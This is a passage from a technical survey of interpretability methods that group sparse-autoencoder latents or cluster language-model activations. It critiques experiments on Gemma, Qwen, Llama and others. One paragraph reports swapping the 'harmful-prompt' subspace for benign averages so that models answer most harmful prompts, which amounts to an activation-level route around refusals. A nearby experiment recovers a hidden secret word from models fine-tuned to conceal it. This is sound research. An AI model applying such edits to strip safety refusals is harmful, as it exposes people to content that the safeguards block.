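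The statistical model is an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i fires and −1 if it doesn't. The model gives each pattern of firing a probability

$$p(\mathbf{s})\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j+\sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the link between latents i and j after accounting for all the others. If latents for tax and law fire together only because both tend to fire when a latent for business news does, their coupling should be close to zero. Bhalla et al. then ran a community detection algorithm on the absolute values of the couplings. Latents that exclude each other, like those for Monday and Tuesday, can therefore end up in one group as easily as latents that fire together.

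Without using labels, this procedure recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias from an SAE with 32,768 latents. It also found an unexpected group that orders scientific text by how uncertain a measurement is. That group remains a hypothesis about the model, because the steering experiments moved activations along structures the researchers already knew and did not use these groups.

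Tests on artificial data show that the quality of the groups depends on the SAE. Each data point combined four of 48 known structures, and the couplings separated the structures cleanly when the SAE used about 8 to 16 active latents. Unrelated structures shared latents when fewer were active, and the latents of one structure split into several groups when more were active. Bhalla and colleagues therefore regard grouping after training as a workaround.

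One reported finding supports grouping latents. The latents of different SAEs matched poorly when compared one by one, but the coordinates that the SAEs gave to points on a known structure matched closely. If this holds more widely, a well-chosen group may be a more stable object of study than any single latent in it.

### Latents that fire in the same passages

Bhalla and colleagues looked for single concepts, but co-activation can also produce much larger groups of latents. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They recorded which latents fired in the same 256-token blocks, computed similarities from these records, and applied spectral clustering to them, without using the decoder directions.

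With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split mainly into dialogue and short messages on one side and scientific papers on the other. The researchers then checked whether latents in the same group also point in similar directions, using two tests:

- They clustered the latents a second time by cosine similarity and measured how far the two sets of groups agreed. Agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the cosine labels.
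- They trained a classifier to predict a latent's co-activation group from its decoder direction. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of a classifier given random directions.

These figures rule out a chance arrangement, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is, because with thousands of latents even modest agreement would be many standard deviations from zero. A random arrangement is also easy to reject, since latents that fire on code should have something in common. Of the five measures, phi matched the decoder directions most closely, but this does not show that its groups are better concepts.

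Dividing the latents evenly into two groups puts about 8,000 in each, so the groups are broad and most blocks will activate some latents from both. Li et al. therefore labelled each block by whichever group had the larger share of its latents firing. The result resembles a classifier of document types, and without an intervention we can't tell whether the model uses "code and mathematics" as a variable.

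### Modules from a handful of prompts

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the most extensive interventions on groups of latents. They built groups that extend across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 16,384 latents per layer. Each prompt gave three worked examples of a relation, such as countries and their capital cities, and then asked for the same relation applied to a new concept, such as China.

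For each prompt, they kept every latent that was among the five strongest in its layer on at least one token. They linked two latents in adjacent layers if their strengths across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. Then they removed latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus and grouped the remaining latents into connected components. Usually only two or three components per prompt had much effect on the output.

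The latents' automatic descriptions were a poor guide to which components mattered. No component from prompts about Spain had a latent whose description mentioned Spain, and some components for the word "beautiful" included latents described as being about Scotland. So the researchers chose components for their modules partly by removing them and checking the output. For the country and translation modules, they kept only the latents that recurred across prompts, such as those in the China component whether the question was about capitals or currencies.

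Removing a module often had the expected effect. When prompted for the capital of China, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After the researchers removed the China module, the most likely answers were other countries' capitals, with Madrid at 39%, Warsaw at 10% and Rome at 9.5%. When they instead removed the module for capital cities, no answer exceeded 12%, and "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai" were all among the top four.

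In the steering experiments, Deng and colleagues removed the module for what the prompt asked about and amplified another one, on prompts worded differently from those used to find the modules. A run succeeded if the model gave the answer that fitted the amplified module. When they replaced both the country and the relation in a question about China's currency, for example, the model answered "Abuja", the capital of Nigeria, with a probability of 70%. The average success rates were:

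| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

With verbs, steering to the synonym, antonym or past-tense relation never worked, whereas steering to the first letter worked 81% of the time. According to Deng's group, the modules for country facts and languages promote a recognizable set of output words, such as cities or Spanish words. Synonyms have no such set, which may explain why steering to them failed. The relation modules may therefore not represent abstract relations. A module that raises the probability of every city name would pass most of these tests without representing the relation "capital of". The researchers saw a similar problem when they steered "sink" towards its past tense and got "sought" and "slid", so that module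 may have represented words that begin with s.

Mislabelling of this kind can arise because many latents fire on only one token in a prompt of a few dozen. If two latents both fire only on the token "China", their correlation is exactly 1, whatever each represents. The correlation therefore finds latents that respond to the same word in the prompt. Only the comparison across prompts and the interventions narrow this down to a concept.

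The researchers also steered with the single latent whose removal changed the output most. For country facts, this succeeded 83% of the time for a new concept (96% with modules), 83% for a new relation (93% with modules) and 75% for both (90% with modules). They conclude that the model spreads a concept over a population of latents. However, a module acts at many layers, while a single latent acts at one. A fairer baseline would use the same number of latents at the same layers, each chosen for its individual effect. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 10 to 15 point gain comes from grouping.

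Removing country modules had small side effects. Accuracy stayed at 100% on questions about other countries and relations and on verbs, and was 93% on translation. The verb modules were much less specific, since removing them lowered accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks.

The country modules are weak evidence that grouping latents captures higher-level features. A China module may represent China more completely than one latent does, but it is no more abstract or general than a good China latent. The relation modules are better candidates for higher-level features, and they were concentrated in later layers, while most country modules began at the first layer. But using a single latent for a relation already worked 83% of the time.

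### How the threshold decides the groups

Grouping latents by connected components is sensitive to the threshold for linking them, because a single link merges two groups. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used this method on an SAE for a small model that plans a car's path. They linked latents whose phi coefficient across driving scenes exceeded 0.35, and obtained four groups with 64, 36, 34 and 27 latents. If any one of the 2,304 possible pairs between the two largest groups had exceeded the threshold, those groups would have merged into one group of 100.

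The groups were easy to interpret at this threshold. One was most active on left turns, one on right turns, and two on driving straight, with one of those two more active in slow or stationary scenes and the other in fast ones. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route instruction 98.3% of the time. This accuracy is less impressive because the model receives the instruction and the recent motion as inputs. The groups recovered information already in the input, much as clusters of text activations recover topics.

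Engels and colleagues varied the threshold for the Mistral latents and looked for the group that best matched the days of the week. All latents merged into one group at low thresholds, and each was on its own at high ones. The weekday group appeared only at thresholds in between, although that range was reasonably wide. The number of neighbours each latent could link to made little difference.

The threshold also determines how broad the groups are. Raising it can only split connected components and lowering it can only merge them, so a series of thresholds always produces a tree, with large groups at the top and single latents at the bottom. Random directions would produce such a tree too, so the tree alone doesn't show that the larger groups formed at lower thresholds represent higher-level features.

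As a check, Gagvani and colleagues repeated the analysis with a community detection method that needs no threshold, and 94.3% of the latents received the same label. An analyst can also report the share of latents in the largest group and how much the groups change at nearby thresholds. The analyst should choose the threshold before anyone reads the labels, because if it is chosen to give the most readable groups, their readability can't be used as evidence.

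### What grouping cannot repair

Grouping can't recover a concept that the SAE missed, because each group's reconstruction uses a subset of the SAE's latents and so lacks whatever part of the activation the SAE leaves out. Filters can remove useful latents too. Deng's 1% cut-off discards any latent as broad as the noun example in the previous section, so this method can find broad features only as unions of narrow latents, even if the SAE already has a good broad latent.

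Absorption is harder to handle. The "starts with S" latent and the "short" latent don't fire together, so a graph built on positive co-activation won't connect them. Cosine similarity probably won't either, since the first letter is only a small part of the "short" latent's direction. The couplings of an Ising model could in principle detect that the two latents exclude each other, but they would also detect exclusion between rival values that have no parent in common with either latent.

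If a method does group the two latents, the group is active on "short", as a parent should be, which repairs the gap in detection. But the direction of the "short" latent still mixes the first letter with everything else about the word. Removing the group at this token would remove the meaning of "short" along with its first letter, so any change in the output could be due to either. Training autoencoders with a hierarchy is meant to prevent this mixture.

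The analyst also has to define a group's activation strength. In Gagvani's work, this is the average over the members, so a group looks weak if only one of its 64 latents fires, however strongly. Taking the maximum avoids this, but then a single mislabelled latent can make the whole group count as active. For steering, the analyst must also decide how strongly to amplify each member, which matters because latents that fire in the same contexts can still push the output in different directions.

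## Clustering the activations themselves

A group of SAE latents can't capture anything the SAE left out. Clustering the activations directly avoids this problem and needs no trained dictionary. The simplest version, suggested in the short proposal *Mechanistic interpretability through clustering*, doesn't need a clustering algorithm either. The analyst chooses one activation, finds the activations nearest to it in a large set of examples, and looks for what those examples share. The proposal demonstrates this on a transformer trained to add four-digit numbers, where the neighbours show which steps pick out the digits to add and which handle the carry. The method suits arithmetic because the analyst knows the relevant variables in advance. With a language model, the analyst doesn't know where to start, and k-means removes the need for a starting point by clustering all the activations at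 once.

### K-means as a sparse code

K-means is also an autoencoder. Its code has one entry per cluster, and its decoder adds up centroids:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\sum_{j=1}^{K} z_j(\mathbf{x})\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_j,\qquad z_j(\mathbf{x})=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\boldsymbol{\mu}_j\text{ is the nearest centroid}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A code with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere is called one-hot. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) point out in *SplInterp* that the squared reconstruction error of an autoencoder with one-hot codes is exactly the quantity that k-means minimises. Every code has one non-zero entry (an L0 of 1), so the loss needs no sparsity penalty.

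The cluster code also can't record how strongly a feature is active. An SAE latent can be active at 0.3 or at 5, but the entry for a cluster is always 1. Suppose activations vary along one direction, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single latent can reconstruct all of them exactly. K-means with m centroids splits the line into m segments and leaves 1/m² of the variance unexplained, so it needs ten centroids to explain 99%. An analyst could easily mistake these ten levels of one feature for ten separate features.

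Budd and colleagues show that a top-k SAE also divides activation space into regions, one for each set of k latents that can be active together. With 200 latents and k = 2, there are up to 19,900 regions, all built from the same 200 directions. K-means instead uses a separate centroid for each region.

A cluster label therefore carries little information. Naming one of 2,048 clusters takes 11 bits per token, whereas a choice of 128 active latents out of 65,536 can carry about 1,330 bits, not counting how strongly each latent is active. The label omits nearly everything about the activation, so the value of clustering depends on which information the label keeps.

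### Two attributes in one activation

Suppose each activation is the sum of two parts, **x** = **a**ᵢ + **b**ⱼ, where **a**ᵢ represents the current word and **b**ⱼ represents the subject of the passage. Each part has 100 possible values, all 200 vectors are perpendicular, and every combination is equally common. To reconstruct the activations exactly, a sparse code needs 200 directions, two of them active at a time, while clustering needs 10,000 centroids, one for each combination.

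With only 100 clusters, one solution is to give each word its own cluster. The centroid for a word is then **a**ᵢ plus the average of all the subject vectors, so the clusters capture all the variation in the word and none of the variation in the subject:

$$\text{variance explained}=\frac{\|\mathbf{a}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{a}\|^2+\|\mathbf{b}\|^2}$$

If both parts have length 1, clusters that follow the word and clusters that follow the subject would each explain 50% of the variance. If the word part has length 2 instead, they would explain 80% and 20% respectively. A compromise, with ten groups of words crossed with ten groups of subjects, also makes 100 clusters but explains only about 9%.

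The k-means objective therefore favours clustering entirely by the attribute with the larger variance, whether or not it is the more abstract one. If the word vectors are longer, the analyst gets 100 clusters of words and no sign that the model represents the subject. Adding clusters doesn't solve the problem, because at 10,000 each cluster is a combination of a word and a subject, such as the word "in" in a medical text, and there is still no cluster for medicine.

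In this example, the analyst could find the subjects in two ways. One is to subtract each activation's centroid from it and run k-means again on the remainders. But this describes each activation with two of 200 vectors, so it is a sparse code with L0 = 2. The other is to keep the word constant, for instance by clustering only the activations at full stops, so that only the subject varies.

Real features are not independent, and clusters can capture a high-level property when many correlated features accompany it. Suppose 30 perpendicular features of length 0.3 all occur in legal documents and nowhere else. Their sum has a length of about 1.6, which is longer than a word vector of length 1. K-means would then probably separate legal text from the rest, while an SAE might spread the property over many latents. Whether clusters capture such properties in practice depends on the model and on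 how the analyst prepares the activations.

### Choices that change the clusters

The layer matters because the balance between the current word and its context changes with depth. The nonlocality scores of latents suggest that clusters at a middle or late layer are more likely to reflect context. The choice of tokens also affects this balance, as the example of the full stops shows.

Subtracting the mean from activations makes a large difference when clustering compares their directions, but none in ordinary k-means, because it leaves every distance unchanged. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, centres activations first because those in the residual stream share a large offset. Suppose two activations share an offset of length 10, and their remaining parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to the offset. Their cosine similarity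 is 0.99 with the offset and 0 without it.

Normalisation means dividing each centred activation by its length. The squared distance between two normalised vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so k-means groups them by direction alone. This avoids using separate clusters for different strengths of the same feature, but it discards the strength. Normalisation also limits the influence of outliers. Without it, an activation 50 times as long as the others counts as much as 2,500 of them in a squared error. SAE training usually keeps relative lengths. Templeton and colleagues, for example, multiplied all activations by the same factor. Comparing clusters of normalised vectors with an ordinary SAE therefore means comparing methods that received different data.

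The number of clusters can reflect a hypothesis about how many features to expect. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* restricts its clustering SAE to between 5 and 50 latents because it treats the dictionary size as the expected number of reasoning mechanisms. Nobody has a comparable estimate for general text, so it is sensible to try a range of sizes and report the results for all of them.

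Clusters can be flat or nested. A nested method splits each cluster separately, which makes it easy to trace a narrow cluster back to a broad one. But it can't undo an early split, and it may have to make the same later split in every branch. In the example above, a tree that separated the words first would then separate the subjects within each word, scattering medicine across 100 unconnected leaves. Flat runs with different numbers of clusters avoid this problem, but the clusters from one run may not fit inside those from another. With either design, k-means can produce different clusters from different starting centroids, so the analyst should repeat the run and check which clusters recur.

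### From 64 clusters to 2,048 in Qwen2.5-7B

An experiment published in September 2026 applied plain k-means to activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model of ordinary size. The author ran up to 512 tokens from each of 50,000 documents through the model and kept the residual stream at layer 20 for every position except the first, which gave nearly 25 million activations. The author centred and normalised them, fitted 64 clusters to a random sample of one million, and then split every cluster in two five times to reach 2,048. The last step assigned every activation to its nearest final cluster.

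Many of the first 64 clusters had obvious labels, such as adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names and biomedical terms. The noun cluster split into physical things and social or abstract ones, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. This is a decent hierarchy for a method that wasn't given the categories. But the verb cluster split into two halves that both contained "is", "was", "are" and "be", and other splits ended in clusters for a single word. One of the 64 clusters had several descendants for the word "in", including one for "in" after a verb, one for "in" at the start of a sentence and one for "in" in medical contexts. These descendants combine a word with its setting, as expected from the two-attribute example when the word has the larger variance.

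A language model judged how coherent the clusters were. In each trial, it saw two sets of 20 text snippets, with one token marked in each snippet. One set held the top 20 examples from a single cluster, and the other held one example from each of 20 other clusters. The model had to pick the single-cluster set, so guessing would be right half the time. In 500 trials per configuration, it was right about 97% of the time for clusters, and nearly as accurate with 64 clusters as with 2,048. It was right about 79% of the time for latents from a 65,536-latent Matryoshka SAE trained on the same layer.

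The author points out a serious problem with this comparison. The test may have penalised the SAE for including its latents' weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidate examples, so its top 20 were the closest 0.01% to the centroid. Each latent had about 39 candidates by the author's estimate, so its top 20 included about half of them. By the same arithmetic, the top 20 for the finest clusters were still the closest 0.4% of their candidates.

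The figure of 39 may be too low. It comes from dividing 2.55 million activations by the number of latents. If those activations are tokens, the estimate ignores that several latents fire on each one. With 50 active latents per token, the average latent would have about 1,900 candidates, and the top 20 would be about 1% of them. The SAE would then still be at a disadvantage, but a smaller one. A fairer test would draw the examples at random from all members of a cluster and from all activations of a latent, or take the same top percentage of each.

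Even a fair version of the test would measure how coherent the clusters are, not how high-level they are. The judge could pass a cluster because all 20 marked tokens are the word "in", and that cluster would score as high as one about grief. The near-perfect result at 64 clusters could therefore come from clusters that mostly capture parts of speech and common words.

The author also intervened on the model by replacing the activation at the last token of a prompt with one that lay in the direction of a chosen centroid from the overall mean, at the original distance from the mean. The first prompt ended in the Java code "import java", which the model normally continued with a package from the java namespace. When the author patched in the centroid of a cluster for "org" in import paths, the model continued with org packages instead. The second prompt broke off mid-sentence after "was". When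 the author patched in the centroid of a cluster for full stops, the model started a new sentence with a capital letter.

These results come from two prompts without controls, and both patches change which token the model seems to have just processed. They show that a centroid can substitute for a typical member of its cluster, but not that it represents a concept broader than the word, because the patch replaces the whole activation.

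### Exemplar Partitioning

K-means requires the analyst to fix the number of clusters, and its centroids may lie where the model never produces an activation. Rumbelow avoids both with Exemplar Partitioning, a version of leader clustering, which dates from the 1970s. It works in four steps:

1. Take a sample of activations, estimate their centre and measure the distances between pairs. Set a threshold at a low percentile p of these distances, so that with p = 1 about 1% of the pairs are closer than the threshold.
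2. Centre and normalise each new activation.
3. Find the nearest exemplar, which is an activation that founded an earlier region. If it is within the threshold, the new activation joins its region. Otherwise the new activation becomes the exemplar of a new region.
4. Stop when a full batch, typically 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplar.

Exemplars never move. Rumbelow found that running means often produced a few huge regions, because a mean that drifts towards the overall average attracts more and more activations. The method still stores each region's mean for later use. The number of regions depends on the data and the threshold, so the analyst still chooses how fine the clusters are by setting p.

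The main test was AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts such as "biographical information about a person". For each concept, Rumbelow used 144 labelled texts to choose the region that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it, and then scored that region on 72 new texts. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. These are the results for layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B:

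| p | Regions | Tokens used to build | AUROC with region means | AUROC with exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 11.9 million | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 3.6 million | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 1.6 million | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.6 million | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 8 | 226 | 0.3 million | 0.889 | 0.866 |

An SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on about four billion tokens, scored 0.911 under the same selection rule. It scored 0.755 when the benchmark used the latent already paired with each concept, but that comparison is unfair to the SAE because it involves no selection. The gain over the SAE is therefore at most 0.026, and it depends on using region means. With exemplars, only the finest dictionary matched the SAE. The result has also changed since *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* first appeared in May 2026, when its abstract gave 0.881,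 which is below the SAE's score.

The roughly thousandfold saving in data is more impressive, although tokens are not the same as compute. But the test is limited evidence about clusters, for two reasons. First, a text's score was the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and the region's representative, even if that token belonged to another region. So the test used each region as a direction, much as it used each latent, and ignored which tokens belonged to the region. Second, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.931. Most of these concepts can evidently be detected from vocabulary, so a high score is weak evidence of abstraction.

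Rumbelow also ran a small experiment that closely matches the two-attribute example. The prompts had the form "40 (blue) red", giving a number, a background colour and a final colour, and the activations came from the last token at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. A coarse threshold gave three regions, which matched the final colours exactly. A finer one gave seven, which matched the six ordered pairs of colours almost perfectly. No threshold gave the background colour its own regions. But with three regions, the second-nearest exemplar was always the one for the background colour. The distances to all the exemplars therefore keep some of the information that the region label discards, but they don't separate an activation into parts.

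A related weakness appeared on RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one attribute without changing others. With 203 regions, the score for changing the intended attribute was only 0.06 with region means and 0.05 with exemplars. One-hot codes are badly suited to such edits because moving an activation to another region changes every attribute that differs between the two regions.

The order of the data affects the regions, since whichever activation arrives first becomes the exemplar. Rumbelow built five dictionaries from shuffled data at each of three thresholds and matched their regions by the cosine between means. A simple statistic from one dictionary predicts which regions recur:

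$$D=\log_{10}\big(n\,c^2\big)$$

Here n is the number of members and c is the length of their average, which is 1 if they all point the same way. Regions in the top fifth by D had an average cosine of 0.80 to 0.83 with their matches, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for those in the bottom fifth. An analyst can use D to set aside regions that probably depend on the order of the data.

The best candidates for high-level clusters came from activations at chosen positions. Rumbelow clustered the last-token activations of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 benign prompts in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. At the best layers, 99% of the harmful prompts in Gemma and all of them in Llama fell in regions with no benign prompts. When K-means was run on word counts with about as many clusters, only 27% of the harmful prompts were separated this way, so vocabulary doesn't explain the separation.

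But harmfulness was split across many clusters. Gemma had 37 regions that contained only harmful prompts and Llama had 91, and these could be identified as related only from the labels. This is much like an SAE that spreads a broad concept over many latents. A coarser threshold would give fewer regions, but they might mix harmful and benign prompts.

The regions did help change the models' behaviour. Rumbelow took the subspace spanned by the means of the harmful regions and replaced each activation's component there with the average component of the benign regions. At layer 14, the share of 32 harmful prompts that the models answered rose from zero to 88% in Gemma and 91% in Llama. Removing the component without replacing it gave 0% and 34%, and removing random directions gave 0% in both. But at the layers where the regions separated the prompts best, the swap reached only 22% and 16%, so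 clean separation was a poor guide to where intervening would have an effect. The experiment also tested a subspace built from dozens of regions, so it doesn't show that any single cluster acts as a unit.

Another experiment used 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Rumbelow clustered only the activations at two fixed formatting tokens before each reply, so the current token could explain little of the variation and the secret word never appeared at those positions. Rumbelow then kept the regions that contained no activations from the original model. In 17 of the 21 models, the secret word was among the four vocabulary entries closest to the mean of one of these regions, and in two more, a region pointed to related words. Picking the right region required knowing the answer, though, and an automatic rule succeeded in only 13 cases. The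 result also depended on the layer. For "gold", the secret word ranked first or second at layers 28 to 36, but below 20,000th at layer 20. The experiment shows that clusters can capture something other than the current token if the analyst keeps that token fixed, although a secret word is not an especially abstract concept.

### Learned codebooks

Changing what clusters have to reconstruct is a more ambitious way to change what they capture. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a codebook of 400 vectors that helps to predict a later layer from an earlier one. An encoder adjusts the activation of each word at, say, layer 8, keeping at least half of the original. The method then replaces the result with the nearest codebook vector, and a small transformer uses these vectors to predict the activations at layer 12.

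The codebook starts from k-means centroids. During training, each vector moves to a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it, which is k-means in small steps. To keep more of the codebook in use, the method assigns each output at random to one of its five nearest vectors, favouring closer ones. Usage was still uneven. For one model and dataset, a codebook of 400 vectors was equivalent to about 139 vectors used equally, and a codebook of 1,200 was equivalent to only about 185.

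Predicting a later layer should favour information that the model carries forward over information it is about to discard. But the decoder also receives the encoder's output directly and can take details from there, which weakens this preference. Garg and colleagues included this direct input so that the codebook could capture mainly high-level concepts. Removing it made the codebook vectors more alike in eight of nine settings. This suggests that the direct input helps keep the vectors distinct, but not that it makes them more abstract.

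Some of the vectors seem to represent more than a word. In RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, "entertainment" was assigned to one vector in a negative review and to another in a positive one. Negative reviews supplied 91% of the words assigned to the first vector, and positive reviews supplied 97% of those assigned to the second. Among sentences with similar vocabulary, pairs with the same sentiment shared codebook vectors 4.3 times as much as pairs with opposite sentiment.

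Fine-tuning probably explains much of this. For Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, which were not fine-tuned, the ratios were only 1.05 and 1.09. The learned codebook thus follows the same rule as k-means, and sentiment stood out where training had made it a large part of the variance.

People found the codebook easier to read than ordinary clusters. Fourteen annotators saw word clouds for 19 film-review sentences and guessed the model's prediction from them. They were right 78% of the time with the codebook and 54% with a hierarchical clustering into 400 groups, where chance was about 50%. The human study did not include an SAE. Language models rated all the methods on a scale from 1 to 3, but the averages were close. The codebook scored 1.89, an SAE that also predicted the later layer scored 1.80, and clustering scored 1.68.

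Garg and colleagues also tested whether concepts mattered by removing them. For each sentence, they found the word that most influenced the model's prediction, removed the direction of its codebook vector from the representation of the whole sentence, and measured the accuracy of a classifier they had trained on such representations. The cross-layer codebook caused the largest drop in accuracy in 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, hierarchical clustering in 3, a single-layer codebook in 2, and the two kinds of SAE in 1 each. On Llama and Qwen, removing the ten most active SAE latents lowered accuracy by less than 2%, whereas removing a codebook vector lowered it by up to 30%.

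That contrast may come from the common offset. K-means centroids of uncentred activations all contain it, and the codebook vectors were alike, with an average cosine of about 0.7 for Qwen. On film reviews, Qwen's accuracy fell from 87% to 61% when the researchers removed the sentence's own vector and to 71% when they removed an unrelated codebook vector, but it did not fall when they removed a random direction. On news articles, removing the unrelated vector lowered accuracy more than removing the sentence's own. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from what the codebook vectors share. The SAEs in this comparison subtract an estimate of the mean, so they had no such advantage, and Garg and colleagues may be wrong to attribute the SAEs' small effects to feature splitting. Centring the codebook vectors before removing them would show how much of the difference remains.

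## Giving each cluster its own decoder

A k-means label discards whatever distinguishes the members of a cluster, such as the subject of the passage in the previous section's two-attribute example. A cluster with its own decoder can recover some of that information by adding a few local directions to the centroid.

### The best decoder for a given partition

Suppose activation space is already divided into regions, and each region has its own decoder, made of a constant plus a linear map that uses at most r directions. Budd and colleagues prove that the lowest squared error comes from the region's mean plus a principal component analysis (PCA) of the activations in that region alone. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most.

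We can prove this one region at a time. Suppose a region contains N activations with mean **x̄** and covariance matrix **C**, and the reconstruction of an activation **x** is **UV**ᵀ**x** + **c**, where **U** has r perpendicular columns of length 1.

1. For any **U** and **V**, the best constant makes the errors average to zero. The decoder then reproduces the mean exactly, and only the displacement **x** − **x̄** is left to reconstruct.
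2. The total squared error becomes

$$N\Big[\operatorname{tr}(\mathbf{C})+\operatorname{tr}\big((\mathbf{V}-\mathbf{U})^\top\mathbf{C}(\mathbf{V}-\mathbf{U})\big)-\operatorname{tr}(\mathbf{U}^\top\mathbf{C}\mathbf{U})\Big]$$

   where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The middle term is never negative, and it vanishes when **V** = **U**.
3. What remains is the region's total variance minus the variance along the columns of **U**. It is smallest when those columns are the r directions of greatest variance.

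For example, suppose the activations in a region vary along three perpendicular directions with variances 9, 4 and 1. The centroid alone leaves an average squared error of 14. Adding a local axis along the first direction reduces this to 5, and adding one along the second reduces it to 1. If each axis also adds a penalty of 2, the totals for zero, one, two and three axes are 14, 7, 5 and 6, so the best decoder uses two. In general, the best decoder keeps exactly the axes whose variance exceeds the penalty, so the number of axes can differ between regions.

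Local axes also change which partition is best. Suppose activations are spread evenly along two parallel lines that are 10 units long and 2 units apart, and are split into two clusters. With centroids alone, one cluster per line leaves an average squared error of 8.3, while cutting across both lines, so that each cluster contains half of each line, leaves only 3.1. K-means therefore tends to mix the two lines. With one local axis per cluster, one cluster per line leaves no error, while cutting across both lines leaves an error of 1.

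Local axes weaken the rule that clusters follow whichever attribute has the larger variance. Here the position along the line varies more, but the local axis captures that variation, so the clusters can separate the lines. This works only if the attribute with the larger variance varies in few directions. A hundred perpendicular word vectors vary in 99 directions, so ten local axes could capture only about a tenth of their variance, and the clusters would still follow the word.

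### Optimal for reconstruction, not for meaning

The theorem holds for any partition, including a random one, so it doesn't show whether the regions correspond to concepts. It also doesn't establish what the axes mean. Budd and colleagues point out that the first coordinate in one region is unrelated to the first coordinate in another. For example, it might track formality in one region and verb tense in another.

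Giving each cluster its own decoder can fragment a high-level feature that applies across many regions. People turned to clusters because of this same problem. In the two-attribute example, 100 word clusters with local axes would each have to learn the direction for medicine separately, and nothing in the decoder would connect the 100 copies. A top-k SAE avoids this because its regions share directions, so a latent for medicine contributes the same direction wherever it is active.

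Sharing also restricts where an SAE's regions can lie. Each region of a top-k SAE is built around the average of its active latents' encoder vectors. Four latents with two active at a time give six regions, but these can't be built around the five corners and centre of a regular pentagon, because no four points have those six points as their pairwise averages. A method with separate decoders doesn't have this restriction.

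Budd and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with 100 points in a plane, drawn from three groups. A top-k SAE had lower error than three k-means centroids, but higher error than the same centroids with one local axis each. We shouldn't expect this order to hold for language models, because the theorem compares decoders on the same partition, and a large SAE has far more regions than any clustering an analyst would fit.

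### How a mixture of factor analyzers works

The mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical method from the 1990s, is close to this optimal decoder. It differs in learning the regions and their directions together and in modelling noise explicitly. It describes how an activation could arise in three steps:

1. Choose a region k, with probability πₖ.
2. Draw R coordinates **z** independently from a standard normal distribution.
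3. Compute the activation as

$$\mathbf{x}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_k+\mathbf{W}_k\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

Here **μ**ₖ is the region's centroid, and the R columns of **W**ₖ are its loadings, the directions in which its members vary. The noise **ε** is independent in each dimension, and its variances form a diagonal matrix **Ψ** that all regions share. Each region is then a Gaussian cloud, long in the directions of its loadings and thin in the others. Adding up the clouds gives the probability density of an activation:

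$$p(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}\big(\mathbf{x};\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_k,\;\mathbf{W}_k\mathbf{W}_k^\top+\mathbf{\Psi}\big)$$

Training uses gradient descent to adjust the centroids, loadings, noise and region probabilities so that the observed activations are as probable as possible. Shafran and colleagues started from k-means centroids, equal region probabilities and random loadings. When they started from random centroids instead, training took 38,880 steps rather than 28,008, and the final centroids were on average 72 apart rather than 108. Starting from randomly chosen activations made training slightly faster than starting from k-means centroids, but the model fitted the data less well. Because the result depends on the starting point, training needs to be run more than once, as with k-means.

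MFA assigns an activation to regions by Bayes' rule. The responsibility of region k is the probability that the activation came from it:

$$r_k(\mathbf{x})=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{x};\boldsymbol{\mu}_k,\mathbf{W}_k\mathbf{W}_k^\top+\mathbf{\Psi})}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{x};\boldsymbol{\mu}_j,\mathbf{W}_j\mathbf{W}_j^\top+\mathbf{\Psi})}$$

The region with the nearest centroid doesn't always have the highest responsibility for an activation. For example, suppose two equally common regions have centroids 6 units apart, and the variance along the line between them is 25 for region A and 1 for region B. If an activation lies on this line, 3.5 units from A's centroid and 2.5 from B's, k-means would assign it to B because B's centroid is closer. But the activation is only 0.7 standard deviations from A's centroid, compared with 2.5 from B's, so A's responsibility for it is 78%.

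If one region has nearly all the responsibility, the activation splits into a centroid and an offset:

$$\mathbf{x}\approx\boldsymbol{\mu}_k+\mathbf{W}_k\hat{\mathbf{z}}_k,\qquad \hat{\mathbf{z}}_k=(\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{W}_k^\top\mathbf{\Psi}^{-1}\mathbf{W}_k)^{-1}\mathbf{W}_k^\top\mathbf{\Psi}^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_k)$$

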